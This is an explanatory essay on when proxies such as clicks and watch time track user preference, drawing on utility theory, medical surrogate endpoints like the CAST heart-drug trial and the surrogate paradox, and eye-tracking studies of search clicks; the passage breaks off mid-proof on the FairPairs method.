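# Clicks, watch time and other proxies for user preference, and when a monotone relation is enough

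## Proxies, preferences and what a monotone relation means

Video sites, search engines, social feeds and chat assistants all choose what a person sees next, and the companies behind them want that choice to match what the person prefers. Because they cannot observe preferences directly, they use proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for what they cannot measure. Clicks, minutes watched, likes and replies all serve as proxies for user preference. A video site's logs, for example, record that a user watched one video for eleven minutes and left another after twenty seconds, but not whether she was glad to have watched the first. So the company counts minutes and tunes its recommendations to raise the count. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) reports that engineers ordinarily train recommenders to predict clicks, views and other engagement,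 on the assumption, which it calls imperfect, that behaviour is a useful guide to what users want, need or value.

Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped relying mainly on click-through rate, the share of people offered a video who click on it, and began relying on watch time and session length. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts one explanation, that click-through rate rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, whereas viewers who stayed had more probably found something worth finishing. This explanation assumes that one signal can track value better than another. In the simplest sense, a signal tracks value if it is higher whenever the value is higher, which mathematicians call a monotone relation. This is a modest requirement, which a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks would meet, and whether it is enough depends on what the company does with the numbers.

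### What the proxy stands for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B, roughly, as taking A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Most philosophers and decision theorists read this as a judgement that explains a person's choices and is distinct from them. Economics has a rival tradition. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and leave mental states out of the theory. According to *Preferences* (2006), in the same encyclopedia, economists have largely not followed him that far, but they still widely use revealed preference, the method that grew out of his proposal. Under this method, a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first.

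Even if we accept its assumptions, the method yields less than a full ranking. Da Silva and Bonini (2026) point out in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that a person's choices can fit no single ordering even if she never directly reverses one, as when she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. When choices do fit an ordering, a finite record of them often fits several. For example, someone who picks a cooking video over the news one evening and over a concert on another hasn't shown whether she prefers the news or the concert.

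The more serious objection is that people choose things they do not want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether she loved them and would like more, or hopes he will put the bowl somewhere else. If it had been a bowl of salad, he could refill it without hesitation. A platform that infers what users want from their behaviour is in the host's position, and may serve more of what they would rather have less of. Kleinberg and his co-authors resolve the conflict by counting the preferences of the patient, long-run self as the person's actual ones. That is a reasonable choice of standard, but it does not follow from any data.

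Other researchers use other standards for "true preference". It may mean a considered judgement, which a person would reach calmly and with full information. It may mean her answer when a survey asks whether a video was worth her time, or it may mean her long-term benefit, such as her well-being some months later. These can differ. A user might sincerely rate every video in an evening's session as worthwhile and still be worse off months later because of the habit. She might also prefer a report on a famine to a comedy out of concern for other people, without expecting to benefit herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out from someone's actual preferences what her ideally considered ones would be. A proxy can therefore be monotone in one kind of true preference and not in another, so a claim that minutes "track what users want" has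 no definite meaning until its author specifies the kind.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth sorts proxies by how they differ from the thing they replace. Some measure only a subset of the features that matter. Others cover all the features but combine them with too simple a formula. Still others measure something that nobody cares about in itself but that correlates with something people do care about. Clicks and watch time are mostly of this last kind, so any link between them and preference depends on how people behave and can change when their behaviour does.

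### What order alone guarantees

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. For a finite set of options, a person's preferences have such a function exactly when they are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A). Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300. More generally, applying any strictly increasing function to the utilities, called a monotone transformation, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

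Suppose that for one user the proxy m is an exactly monotone function of utility u, so that m(A) > m(B) whenever u(A) > u(B), and equal utilities give equal proxies. Then sorting videos by m gives the same order as sorting them by u, even if the site withdraws some of the videos. Monotonicity is therefore enough for a system that only has to pick the best of several known items for one person. The proxy can be badly miscalibrated without changing the order. For example, if three videos are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a user and she watches them for 2, 3 and 50 minutes, watch time greatly exaggerates her enthusiasm for the last video but still puts all three in the right order.

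A preference order ranks options but doesn't show how far apart they are. A cardinal utility function also represents how strongly a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, compared with how strongly they prefer Cardiff to Bangkok. Averages and totals depend on these distances, and companies that run recommenders compute both constantly.

### Averages over uncertain outcomes

A recommender seldom knows exactly what outcome an option will produce. Suppose option A always gives a user a utility of 5, option B gives 0 or 9 with equal chance, and the proxy is utility squared. Squaring is strictly increasing for non-negative numbers, so the proxy ranks individual outcomes in the same order as utility does.

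| Option | Utility | Mean utility | Proxy (utility squared) | Mean proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 5 | 5 | always 25 | 25 |
| B | 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 0 or 81 | 40.5 |

A has the higher mean utility, 5 to 4.5, but B has the higher mean proxy, 40.5 to 25. Squaring makes B's gamble look better because it enlarges differences more at the top of the scale. Going from 5 to 9 adds 4 units of utility and 56 units of proxy, while falling from 5 to 0 removes 5 units of utility but only 25 of proxy.

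A proxy that flattens out at the top errs in the opposite direction. If the proxy is the square root of utility and option C always gives a utility of 4, B has the higher mean utility (4.5 versus 4), but C has the higher mean proxy (2 versus 1.5). The same can happen in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their outcomes. If one version makes every viewing moderately good and the other makes half of them excellent and half worthless, the average of a monotone proxy can be higher for the version with the lower mean utility, and collecting more viewings won't correct the error.

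Monotonicity is enough for comparing averages in one situation, when for every level of utility, one option is at least as likely as the other to exceed that level. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The dominant option has at least as high a mean utility, and at least as high a mean on every increasing proxy. For example, an option that gives a utility of 5 or 9 with equal chance dominates A, and its mean is higher whether the proxy is the square of utility or its square root. B does not dominate A, because B is sometimes worse.

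Averages generally need a cardinal scale, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive one from preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. The method finds the odds at which she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they are set at 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and each number is four times its earlier value plus one.

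The theorem requires four things of her preferences over lotteries:

- They are complete.
- They are transitive.
- They are continuous: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- They satisfy independence: mixing the same third prize, at the same odds, into two options does not change which she prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function whose expected value, the average weighted by probability, ranks every lottery as she does. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, au + b with a greater than zero. She may pick the zero and the unit, and the preferences settle everything else. (Real people often break the independence condition, and without seeming irrational, so even this scale is an idealisation.)

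If a proxy equals 4u + 1, its mean is four times mean utility plus one, and A correctly beats B by 21 to 19. A proxy that is not a straight-line function of utility over the whole range of outcomes will misorder some pair of gambles. To rank averages reliably, minutes would therefore have to be affine in value, with the fortieth minute signifying as much extra value as the first. Most people mean far less than this when they say that watch time goes up with satisfaction.

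### Totals over several users

Summing a proxy across people can mislead even when each person's proxy is an affine function of their utility. Suppose user 1 watches ten minutes per unit of utility, user 2 watches one minute per unit, and a site is choosing between two designs, X and Y.

| Design | Utility, user 1 | Utility, user 2 | Total utility | Minutes, user 1 | Minutes, user 2 | Total minutes |
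|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 6 | 9 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 7 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

X has the greater total utility, 9 to 7, but Y has the greater total of minutes, 52 to 36. Each user's minutes are a linear function of her utility, so for each user separately, minutes would rank designs and even gambles correctly. The totals reverse because user 1 spends ten more minutes for each extra unit of utility, which gives her preferences ten times the weight of user 2's in the total of minutes. The reversal also requires the two users to disagree. If both had preferred X, total minutes would have been higher for X under any monotone proxy, even if the relation between minutes and utility differed between the users.

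The verdict that X is really better assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both people. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction does not establish this. Two travellers can rank the three cities alike and accept the same odds for Bangkok, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other two. Each person's zero and unit can be chosen arbitrarily, and no lottery ties one person's scale to another's. Neth's model adds up the well-being of different people when its features represent that, so it also takes the problem of comparison as solved. A critic of total minutes who appeals to total utility needs some account of the common unit. But the company that adds up minutes has the same problem, because it in effect assumes that a minute is worth the same to everybody.

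Personalisation avoids some of this. A site that can show Y to user 1 and X to user 2 only needs to know how each user ranks the two, which it can infer from the minutes watched. Those rankings are not enough to judge a change that affects everyone, such as a new ranking formula or a redesigned home page, if some users gain and others lose.

### How real signals depart from monotonicity

So far we have assumed that the proxy never puts two outcomes in the wrong order for any one user. Actual signals do misorder outcomes, for at least four reasons.

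One is noise, as when a phone rings and a viewer abandons a video she was enjoying, or another viewer falls asleep and lets a video play to the end. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), on short-form video, treats behaviour as a noisy measure of preference and cites evidence that surveys can reveal interest that watch time, likes and shares miss. Despite the noise, the relation may still be monotone on average, so that over many viewings a user spends more time on videos she values more, although the order can be reversed for any single pair. If the errors are not biased in either direction, averaging over more data will reduce their effect.

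More data of the same kind will not remove dependence on context. People click a search result partly because it is at the top of the page, which is one reason researchers came to read clicks as comparisons between results. Offline choices also depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange, even though her taste for apples is the same in both cases.

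The signal can also depend on the item. A user who loves a one-minute clip can watch it for at most a minute unless she replays it, but she may watch five minutes of a dull lecture before giving up. *Mend the Measurement Gap* makes the general point that a video's duration affects its watch time. The chips and the salad are a related case, since eating more is better evidence of wanting more for one than for the other. Watch time may therefore be monotone in preference within a group of similar videos but misleading between groups.

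Finally, the relation can change under optimisation. Logs record how minutes and value were related among the videos that users happened to see. A company that tunes its system to raise minutes needs a stronger, causal relation, in which the changes that raise minutes also raise value. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true utility in some neighbourhood of the starting point, but such a proxy can still fail further from that point. His example is a university department that maximises its publication count, which at first produces more good research and later produces variations on the same paper.

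## What medical trials showed about substitute outcomes since 1989

Medical researchers ran into problems with proxies before web companies did. Finding out whether a treatment helps people live longer or better can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood glucose or tumour size. Statisticians call this measure a surrogate and the result that matters the true outcome. In the best-known case, the true outcome was survival, which corresponds to user preference on a video site. Survival is easier to measure because researchers who wait long enough can count deaths, whereas nobody observes preference directly.

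### The heart drugs that raised mortality

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats but did not know whether suppressing them saved lives. After an encouraging pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients.

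The trial tested the surrogate under favourable conditions, because it randomised only patients whose extra beats had already subsided on a drug. The investigators first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used heart recordings to see whether the beats subsided. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and one of the drugs had reduced the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomised these responders to an active drug or a placebo.

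The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months. Among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 33 died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 (7.7%) on the drugs and 22 (3.0%) on placebo. The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, so even the low end means a 60% higher risk. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives slightly higher final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

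The investigators kept testing moricizine but redesigned the trial to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped the moricizine arm as well in August 1991, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, cite an estimate of more than 50,000 deaths from flecainide. Any such estimate has to extrapolate from the trial to everyone who took the drug, and the *Preliminary report* left open whether its results applied to other kinds of patient.

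The evidence for using extra heartbeats as a surrogate was that patients who had more of them died more often. The trial did not contradict this monotone relation across patients. But prescribing the drugs to save lives required a causal relation, in which reducing a patient's extra heartbeats with a drug also reduces her risk of dying.

### Prentice's criteria

In the year the first two drugs failed, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives it as an equivalence between two tests: testing whether a treatment has no effect on the surrogate must amount to testing whether it has no effect on the true outcome. Prentice's working criteria for this are:

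- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Once we know a patient's surrogate level, knowing whether she had the treatment tells us nothing more about her outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. In the heart trial, it would require that a patient who has five extra heartbeats an hour on flecainide face the same risk as a patient who has the same number without the drug.

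Other statisticians found several faults in the definition. It covers whether there is an effect but leaves out the direction. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the surrogate and the outcome may also share causes, such as a patient's general health. If they do, comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate level is not equivalent to holding the surrogate fixed by experiment.

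*On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* objects to an earlier calculation about breast cancer trials. The calculation relied on Prentice's criterion and implied that a trial recording only predictors of death would yield nearly three times as much information about the treatment's effect on mortality as a trial recording the deaths themselves. This follows from the criterion because, if the surrogate captures the treatment's full effect, the deaths add only chance variation. The paper calls the results technically correct but considers the criterion the fundamental problem.

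### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that even surrogates that meet the established criteria can indicate the wrong direction for a treatment's effect on the true outcome. A treatment may raise the surrogate on average, and the surrogate may raise the true outcome on average, while the treatment lowers the true outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox.

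Suppose every patient starts with a surrogate level of 10. In group 1, which is half the patients, treatment raises the surrogate by 3, and each unit of surrogate adds 0.1 to the outcome. In group 2, the other half, treatment lowers the surrogate by 1, and each unit adds 1. Group 1 is also healthier to begin with.

| Patients | Surrogate, untreated | Surrogate, treated | Outcome per unit of surrogate | Outcome, untreated | Outcome, treated |
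|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 13 | 0.1 | 20 | 20.3 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 10 | 11 | 0.55 | 15 | 14.65 |

Treatment raises the surrogate by 1 on average, and each unit of the surrogate improves the outcome by 0.55 on average, so multiplying the two predicts a gain of 0.55. The outcome actually falls by 0.35, because treatment raises the surrogate most in the patients who benefit least from the increase. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities vary together, and here the covariance is −0.9.

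In the example, a higher level of the surrogate is better for every patient, and the treatment acts only through the surrogate. The example even meets Prentice's last criterion, but only because you can tell from a patient's level (9, 10 or 13) whether they had the treatment.

### Three conditions that fix the sign

Later work found conditions that rule the paradox out. Write S₁ and S₀ for the surrogate with and without treatment, Y₁ and Y₀ for the outcome, and μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) for the average outcome of treated and untreated patients whose surrogate level is s. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, list three conditions in their supplement:

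- Rising outcome: at higher surrogate levels the whole distribution of the outcome is higher, so μ₀(s) never falls as s rises.
- Upward shift: whatever level we pick, at least as large a share of treated patients as of untreated patients is above it.
- No harm at equal levels: treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate level, so μ₁(s) is never below μ₀(s).

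The proof starts from an identity that Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, use, and then adds and subtracts a single term, E[μ₀(S₁)], where E means the average:

E[Y₁] − E[Y₀] = E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)]

= E[μ₁(S₁) − μ₀(S₁)] + (E[μ₀(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)])

The first bracket can't be negative, because there is no harm at equal levels. The second can't be negative either, because the upward shift is first-order stochastic dominance, which never lowers the average of a rising function such as μ₀. So the treatment can't lower the average outcome. (The argument needs both curves to be defined over the surrogate levels it uses.)

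Ma and colleagues report that an earlier version of the conditions, by Wu and others, uses averages instead of distributions and needs only one of the two curves to rise. The distributional version has a stronger conclusion. If we replace the outcome with a yes-or-no variable for whether it exceeds some level y, the same two lines show that treatment does not lower the chance of exceeding y. This holds for every y, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how we scale the outcome. Ju and Geng (2010) had argued in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* for comparing distributions when the outcome is continuous or comes in ordered grades.

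The worked example violates the upward-shift condition, because every untreated patient has a surrogate level above 9.5 but only half of the treated patients do. Its numbers are compatible with the other two conditions. The average outcome rises from 9 to 15 to 20.3 as the surrogate rises from 9 to 10 to 13, and one rising curve can pass through all three points for both treated and untreated patients.

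However, which condition fails depends on where patients start. Suppose group 1 starts at a surrogate level of 9 with an outcome of 5, group 2 starts at 12 with an outcome of 15, and the treatment has the same effects as before. Surrogate levels are 9 and 12 without treatment and 12 and 11 with it, so the distribution now shifts upwards, but the average outcome still falls by 0.35. This time there is harm at equal levels, because treated patients at level 12 have an outcome of 5.3, while untreated patients at that level have 15. These are different patients, since the treatment moved group 1 up to level 12 and group 2 down from it.

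### Three routes to the paradox

The conditions show when the sign can be trusted, but they don't explain what goes wrong when it can't. *Criteria for surrogate end points* proposes calling a surrogate that avoids the paradox a "consistent surrogate". In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) started from weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues. He required only a strong positive correlation between the surrogate and the outcome, which is usually all that a researcher has seen, and identified three ways a surrogate can be inconsistent.

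A treatment can affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. This is the natural explanation for the heart trial's result, though the investigators could not explain how the drugs killed patients. The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, and researchers already knew that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. If both patterns held among the randomised patients, then by the proof, the only remaining explanation is that the drugs harmed patients relative to untreated patients with the same number of extra beats.

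A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding, where something else raises both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose robust patients have a marker level of 4 and an outcome of 10, frail patients have a marker level of 2 and an outcome of 5, and each extra unit of the marker lowers the outcome by 0.2. Across patients, the marker and the outcome rise together, but a drug that raises everyone's marker by 2 lowers everyone's outcome by 0.4. Extra heartbeats might likewise have been partly a sign of a damaged heart. That could explain why suppressing them didn't help, but it would not by itself account for 34 additional deaths.

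The remaining way a surrogate can mislead is through a lack of transitivity. In the worked example, treatment raises the surrogate in some people, but the surrogate affects the outcome in others.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents the routes as three questions for researchers considering a surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients directly? Might confounding explain the association? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Researchers who can answer "probably not" to all three have more reason to trust the surrogate, but the paper acknowledges that the assessment is subjective.

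### What data can test

Regulators still use surrogates because waiting for final outcomes also has drawbacks. Hsiao and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration approved Jardiance for type 2 diabetes because it affected blood glucose, and that results two years later showed fewer cardiovascular deaths. The agency also approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain. Later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

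In a trial that records both the surrogate and the outcome, researchers can estimate every quantity in the three conditions, and Hsiao and others have developed statistical tests for these conditions. A failed test is hard to interpret because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment can violate one and still help. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers alternative conditions that also involve only observed data. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe these alternatives as sufficient and almost necessary, so a helpful treatment is less likely to fail them.

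A bigger difficulty is that researchers want to use the surrogate in the next trial, where they won't measure the outcome. They can check the upward shift in that trial, because it involves only the surrogate. They can check the other two conditions only in the old trial, and they have to assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome has not changed since.

Hsiao and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how much the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to change to reverse the conclusion. They estimate the curves μ₁ and μ₀ from the old trial, generate many alternative curves within a chosen distance of them, and apply each pair to the surrogate values from the new trial. Each pair gives one possible effect on the outcome, and the share of negative effects indicates how seriously to take the paradox. If only curves very different from the estimates produce harm, the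 surrogate is fairly safe. The answer still depends on which curves the analyst allows and how far they may be from the estimates, and the new trial has no outcome data to settle either choice.

Researchers can use several earlier trials to see how much the relation between surrogate and outcome has varied. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses that variation to estimate the probability of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, in a new study. Its evidence includes simulations in three settings where the paradox is likely and three where it is unlikely. Each simulation has ten studies of 100 patients, but few treatments have been tested in ten comparable trials. An older tool, the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest gain in the surrogate that predicts no harm to the outcome,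 and it also requires several past trials.

Hughes and colleagues distinguish individual-level surrogates, which go with the outcome from patient to patient, from trial-level surrogates, for which the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across several trials. Extra heartbeats had individual-level evidence. The method they propose uses only ranks, so no monotone rescaling of the surrogate or the outcome can change the result. It takes the probability that a random treated patient scores higher than a random untreated one, counting ties as half, and compares this probability for the surrogate and for the outcome. But ranks discard information. In the worked example the probability is one half for both, so the method would avoid the misleading rise in the surrogate's average but would also miss the fall in the outcome.

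Even when a surrogate correctly predicts that a treatment helps on average, the treatment can harm some patients. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which treatment never lowers anyone's surrogate, a higher surrogate never hurts anyone, and treatment improves the average outcome by 0.03, yet it harms 23.5% of patients. The case satisfies Prentice's last criterion and the conditions of Wu and others. They give the real example of warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some of the people who take it.

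A trial can't observe how the same patient would fare both with and without the drug. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a range of ways in which those two results might be linked, and choose the rescaling of the surrogate that does best in the worst case. When the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the method shrinks the surrogate's weight towards zero, which in effect means ignoring it.

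### The same conditions for a recommender

Suppose a video site wants to know whether a new ranking formula makes users more satisfied, but it records only watch time. "Rising outcome" means that under the present formula, users who watch more are more satisfied on average. "Upward shift" means that for any number of minutes, at least as many users exceed it under the new formula as under the old. A formula that adds forty minutes a day for heavy viewers and takes away five for everyone else can raise average watch time and still fail this condition. "No harm at equal levels" means that people who watch for an hour under the new formula are at least as satisfied as those who do so under the old one.

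Platforms have since adopted surrogates in their own A/B tests, and the site can check the upward shift in minutes watched from the logs of any such test. To check the other two conditions, it needs some measure of satisfaction, such as a survey. A survey from last year may be enough to show that satisfaction rises with minutes under the old formula, but it can't show that an hour under the new formula is as satisfying. A formula that ends each clip on an unanswered question, for example, may keep people watching without their enjoying it as much.

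## Search clicks read as comparisons, 2002–2012

Web search researchers can check a proxy against its goal fairly easily, because they can show people a query with its results and ask which result is more useful. They usually take relevance, meaning how well human judges think a result meets the need behind the query, as the true preference. The proxy is the click, which search engines record in huge numbers with almost no effort. Some early systems treated every click as an endorsement of the page.

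Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested that reading by recording where people looked before they clicked. In phase one, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as when New York held its Democratic primaries, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. In phase two, the researchers recruited 22 more students and reordered the results for some of them without telling them. Of the 16 students with usable data, six saw Google's own ranking, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the ranking reversed.

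Five judges then ranked the results by how promising their abstracts looked (an abstract is the title, snippet and address that the search engine displays). The judges saw the phase-one abstracts in random order, so Google's ranking could not influence them. When two judges both had a preference between two abstracts, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

### Why a click rate is a poor score

Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked far more on the top one. Position affected clicks as well as relevance, so the gap didn't arise only because Google had put the better result first. In the swapped condition, judges considered the second result more relevant on 36 results pages, and students clicked only the top result on 10 of them and only the second on 7. On the 28 pages where the top result was more relevant, the counts were 15 and 1.

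Joachims and his co-authors called this effect of position "trust bias" because they thought students trusted Google to put the best result first. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer article on the same experiments, presents the effect as a finding and trust as a conjecture about its cause.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims studied a search engine for the arXiv, an archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than they clicked the fifth. Radlinski and Joachims call this presentation bias, meaning any effect on clicks that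 comes from a result's position rather than its relevance.

Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results on the page. Students who saw the reversed rankings clicked on less relevant results, whose average position in the judges' order worsened from 2.10 to 2.45. A click therefore indicates less relevance when the alternatives are worse. To turn a click rate into an absolute score, a company would need to know how much its users trust the ranking and how good the other results are, both of which are hard to measure.

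### Preferred to the result above

In 2002 Joachims proposed training a search engine on comparisons extracted from clicks. Suppose a user sees seven results and clicks the first, third and fifth. She probably read down the list, so she saw the second result and passed over it before clicking the third. Under the rule, the third result counts as preferred to the second, and the fifth as preferred to the second and fourth. The rule yields no comparisons involving the sixth and seventh, which she may never have seen. The 2007 article compares this to revealed preference in economics.

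The eye tracking supports the assumption about reading order. Before students clicked the third result, they had looked at the second 82.6% of the time and the first 73.9%. They looked at the result just below a click only about half the time. The rule also allows for trust bias, because it is used to infer a preference only when a user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one.

Joachims and colleagues compared several rules with the judges' preferences, which random guessing would match half the time. For phase two, they also had judges rank the actual web pages.

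| Rule | Abstracts, phase one | Abstracts, phase two | Pages, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result is better than skipped results above it | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last clicked result is better than skipped results above it | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Clicked result is better than an unclicked one just below it | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Later click is better than earlier click | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
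| *Agreement between two judges* | 89.5% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

The skip-above rule's accuracy is close to the rate at which judges agree with each other, and matches it on the phase-two abstracts. The rule was right 88.0% of the time with Google's ranking, 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the ranking reversed, but these differences were not statistically significant. The rule that compares a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it was right 84.1% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule mostly repeats Google's own order. It would be right 62.4% of the time even if users always clicked the top result blindly.

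These are averages over a few dozen students and ten questions. They show that the relation between clicks and relevance is monotone on average, within a single page of results, and that about one inferred preference in five is wrong.

Users decide whether to click after reading only the abstract, so the last column of the table compares the rules with judgements of the pages themselves. Agreement with the skip-above rule falls from 83.1% for abstracts to 78.2% for pages, and the average drop across most of the rules is about three points. None of the individual drops is statistically significant. The abstracts were therefore a fair guide to the pages for these questions, but there is no reason to expect the same on sites whose publishers use titles to compete for clicks.

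A more damaging objection is that, as Radlinski and Joachims point out, every preference the rule produces favours a lower result over a higher one, so an engine could satisfy all of them by reversing its ranking. Suppose result A is above result B, and of 100 users, 90 click only on A while 10 skip it and click on B. The rule extracts ten preferences for B over A and none for A over B, since a click on the top result has nothing above it to be compared with. A learning algorithm trained to satisfy as many of these preferences as possible will put B first.

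Users' later searches provide some comparisons that do more than reverse the original list, since they can favour a page it did not contain. In phase two, students ran an average of 2.2 queries per question, and about 40% of all queries got no clicks. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that result is probably better than the top two results for "oed". Joachims and colleagues found that such inferences agreed with the judges 84.2% of the time for abstracts and 84.5% for pages. When the earlier query did get clicks, however, inferring that the later clicked result was better than those skipped earlier was right only about 70% of the time, and no better than chance in the reversed condition. The researchers suspect that users no longer remembered the earlier list well enough to compare.

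### What a comparison removes and what it keeps

Suppose a result's click rate is its relevance multiplied by a position factor, which is 0.6 for the upper place and 0.3 for the lower one. Result A has relevance 0.4 and result B has relevance 0.5, so B should be on top, but the engine has put A there.

| Situation | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Order implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always on top | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | A over B (wrong) |
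| Positions swapped at random | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | B over A (right) |
| Swapped at random, and A's title raises its clicks by half | 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.27 | 0.225 | A over B (wrong) |

If each result is on top half the time, both have an average position factor of 0.45. This lowers both click rates by the same proportion, so it can't change their order. The misleading title affects only A, and swapping positions doesn't correct for it. Collecting more clicks won't help either, because the rates will settle at 0.27 and 0.225.

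In general, let the click rate be s × k × r, where r is relevance, s is a distortion that both results share and k is a distortion peculiar to one of them. The ratio of the two click rates doesn't depend on s. It does depend on the two values of k, and the order will be wrong whenever k favours the worse result by more than r favours the better one. Here B is 25% more relevant, so A's title can raise its clicks by up to 25% before the order reverses. **A comparison removes distortion that both options share and keeps distortion peculiar to one of them.**

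Position biased clicks on both results equally only because the engine swapped their order at random. If A had always been on top, the effect of position would have been specific to A, like the effect of its title. A comparison also doesn't show how relevant either result is on its own. B may be more relevant than A even if both are useless to the person searching.

### Random swaps in a live search engine

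Radlinski and Joachims turned random swapping into a method called FairPairs, which works as follows:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether to pair the results as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, or as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on.
2. Swap the two results in each pair with a probability of one half, independently of the other pairs.
3. Show the list to the user.
4. Whenever she clicks the lower result of a pair, count a vote for it over the one above.

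No result moves more than one place, so users hardly notice. Clicks on the upper result don't count, because a user who clicks it may not have looked at the one below. In the example, when each result is in the lower position, users click A at a rate of 0.12 and B at a rate of 0.15, which ranks the two correctly.

Radlinski and Joachims proved that the difference between these two rates has the same sign as the difference in relevance. Let c(x | y) be the probability that a user clicks a lower result of relevance x when the result above it has relevance y. If document i is more relevant than document j, with relevances r and q, the theorem requires c(r | q) to exceed c(q | r). Subtracting and adding c(q | q) gives:

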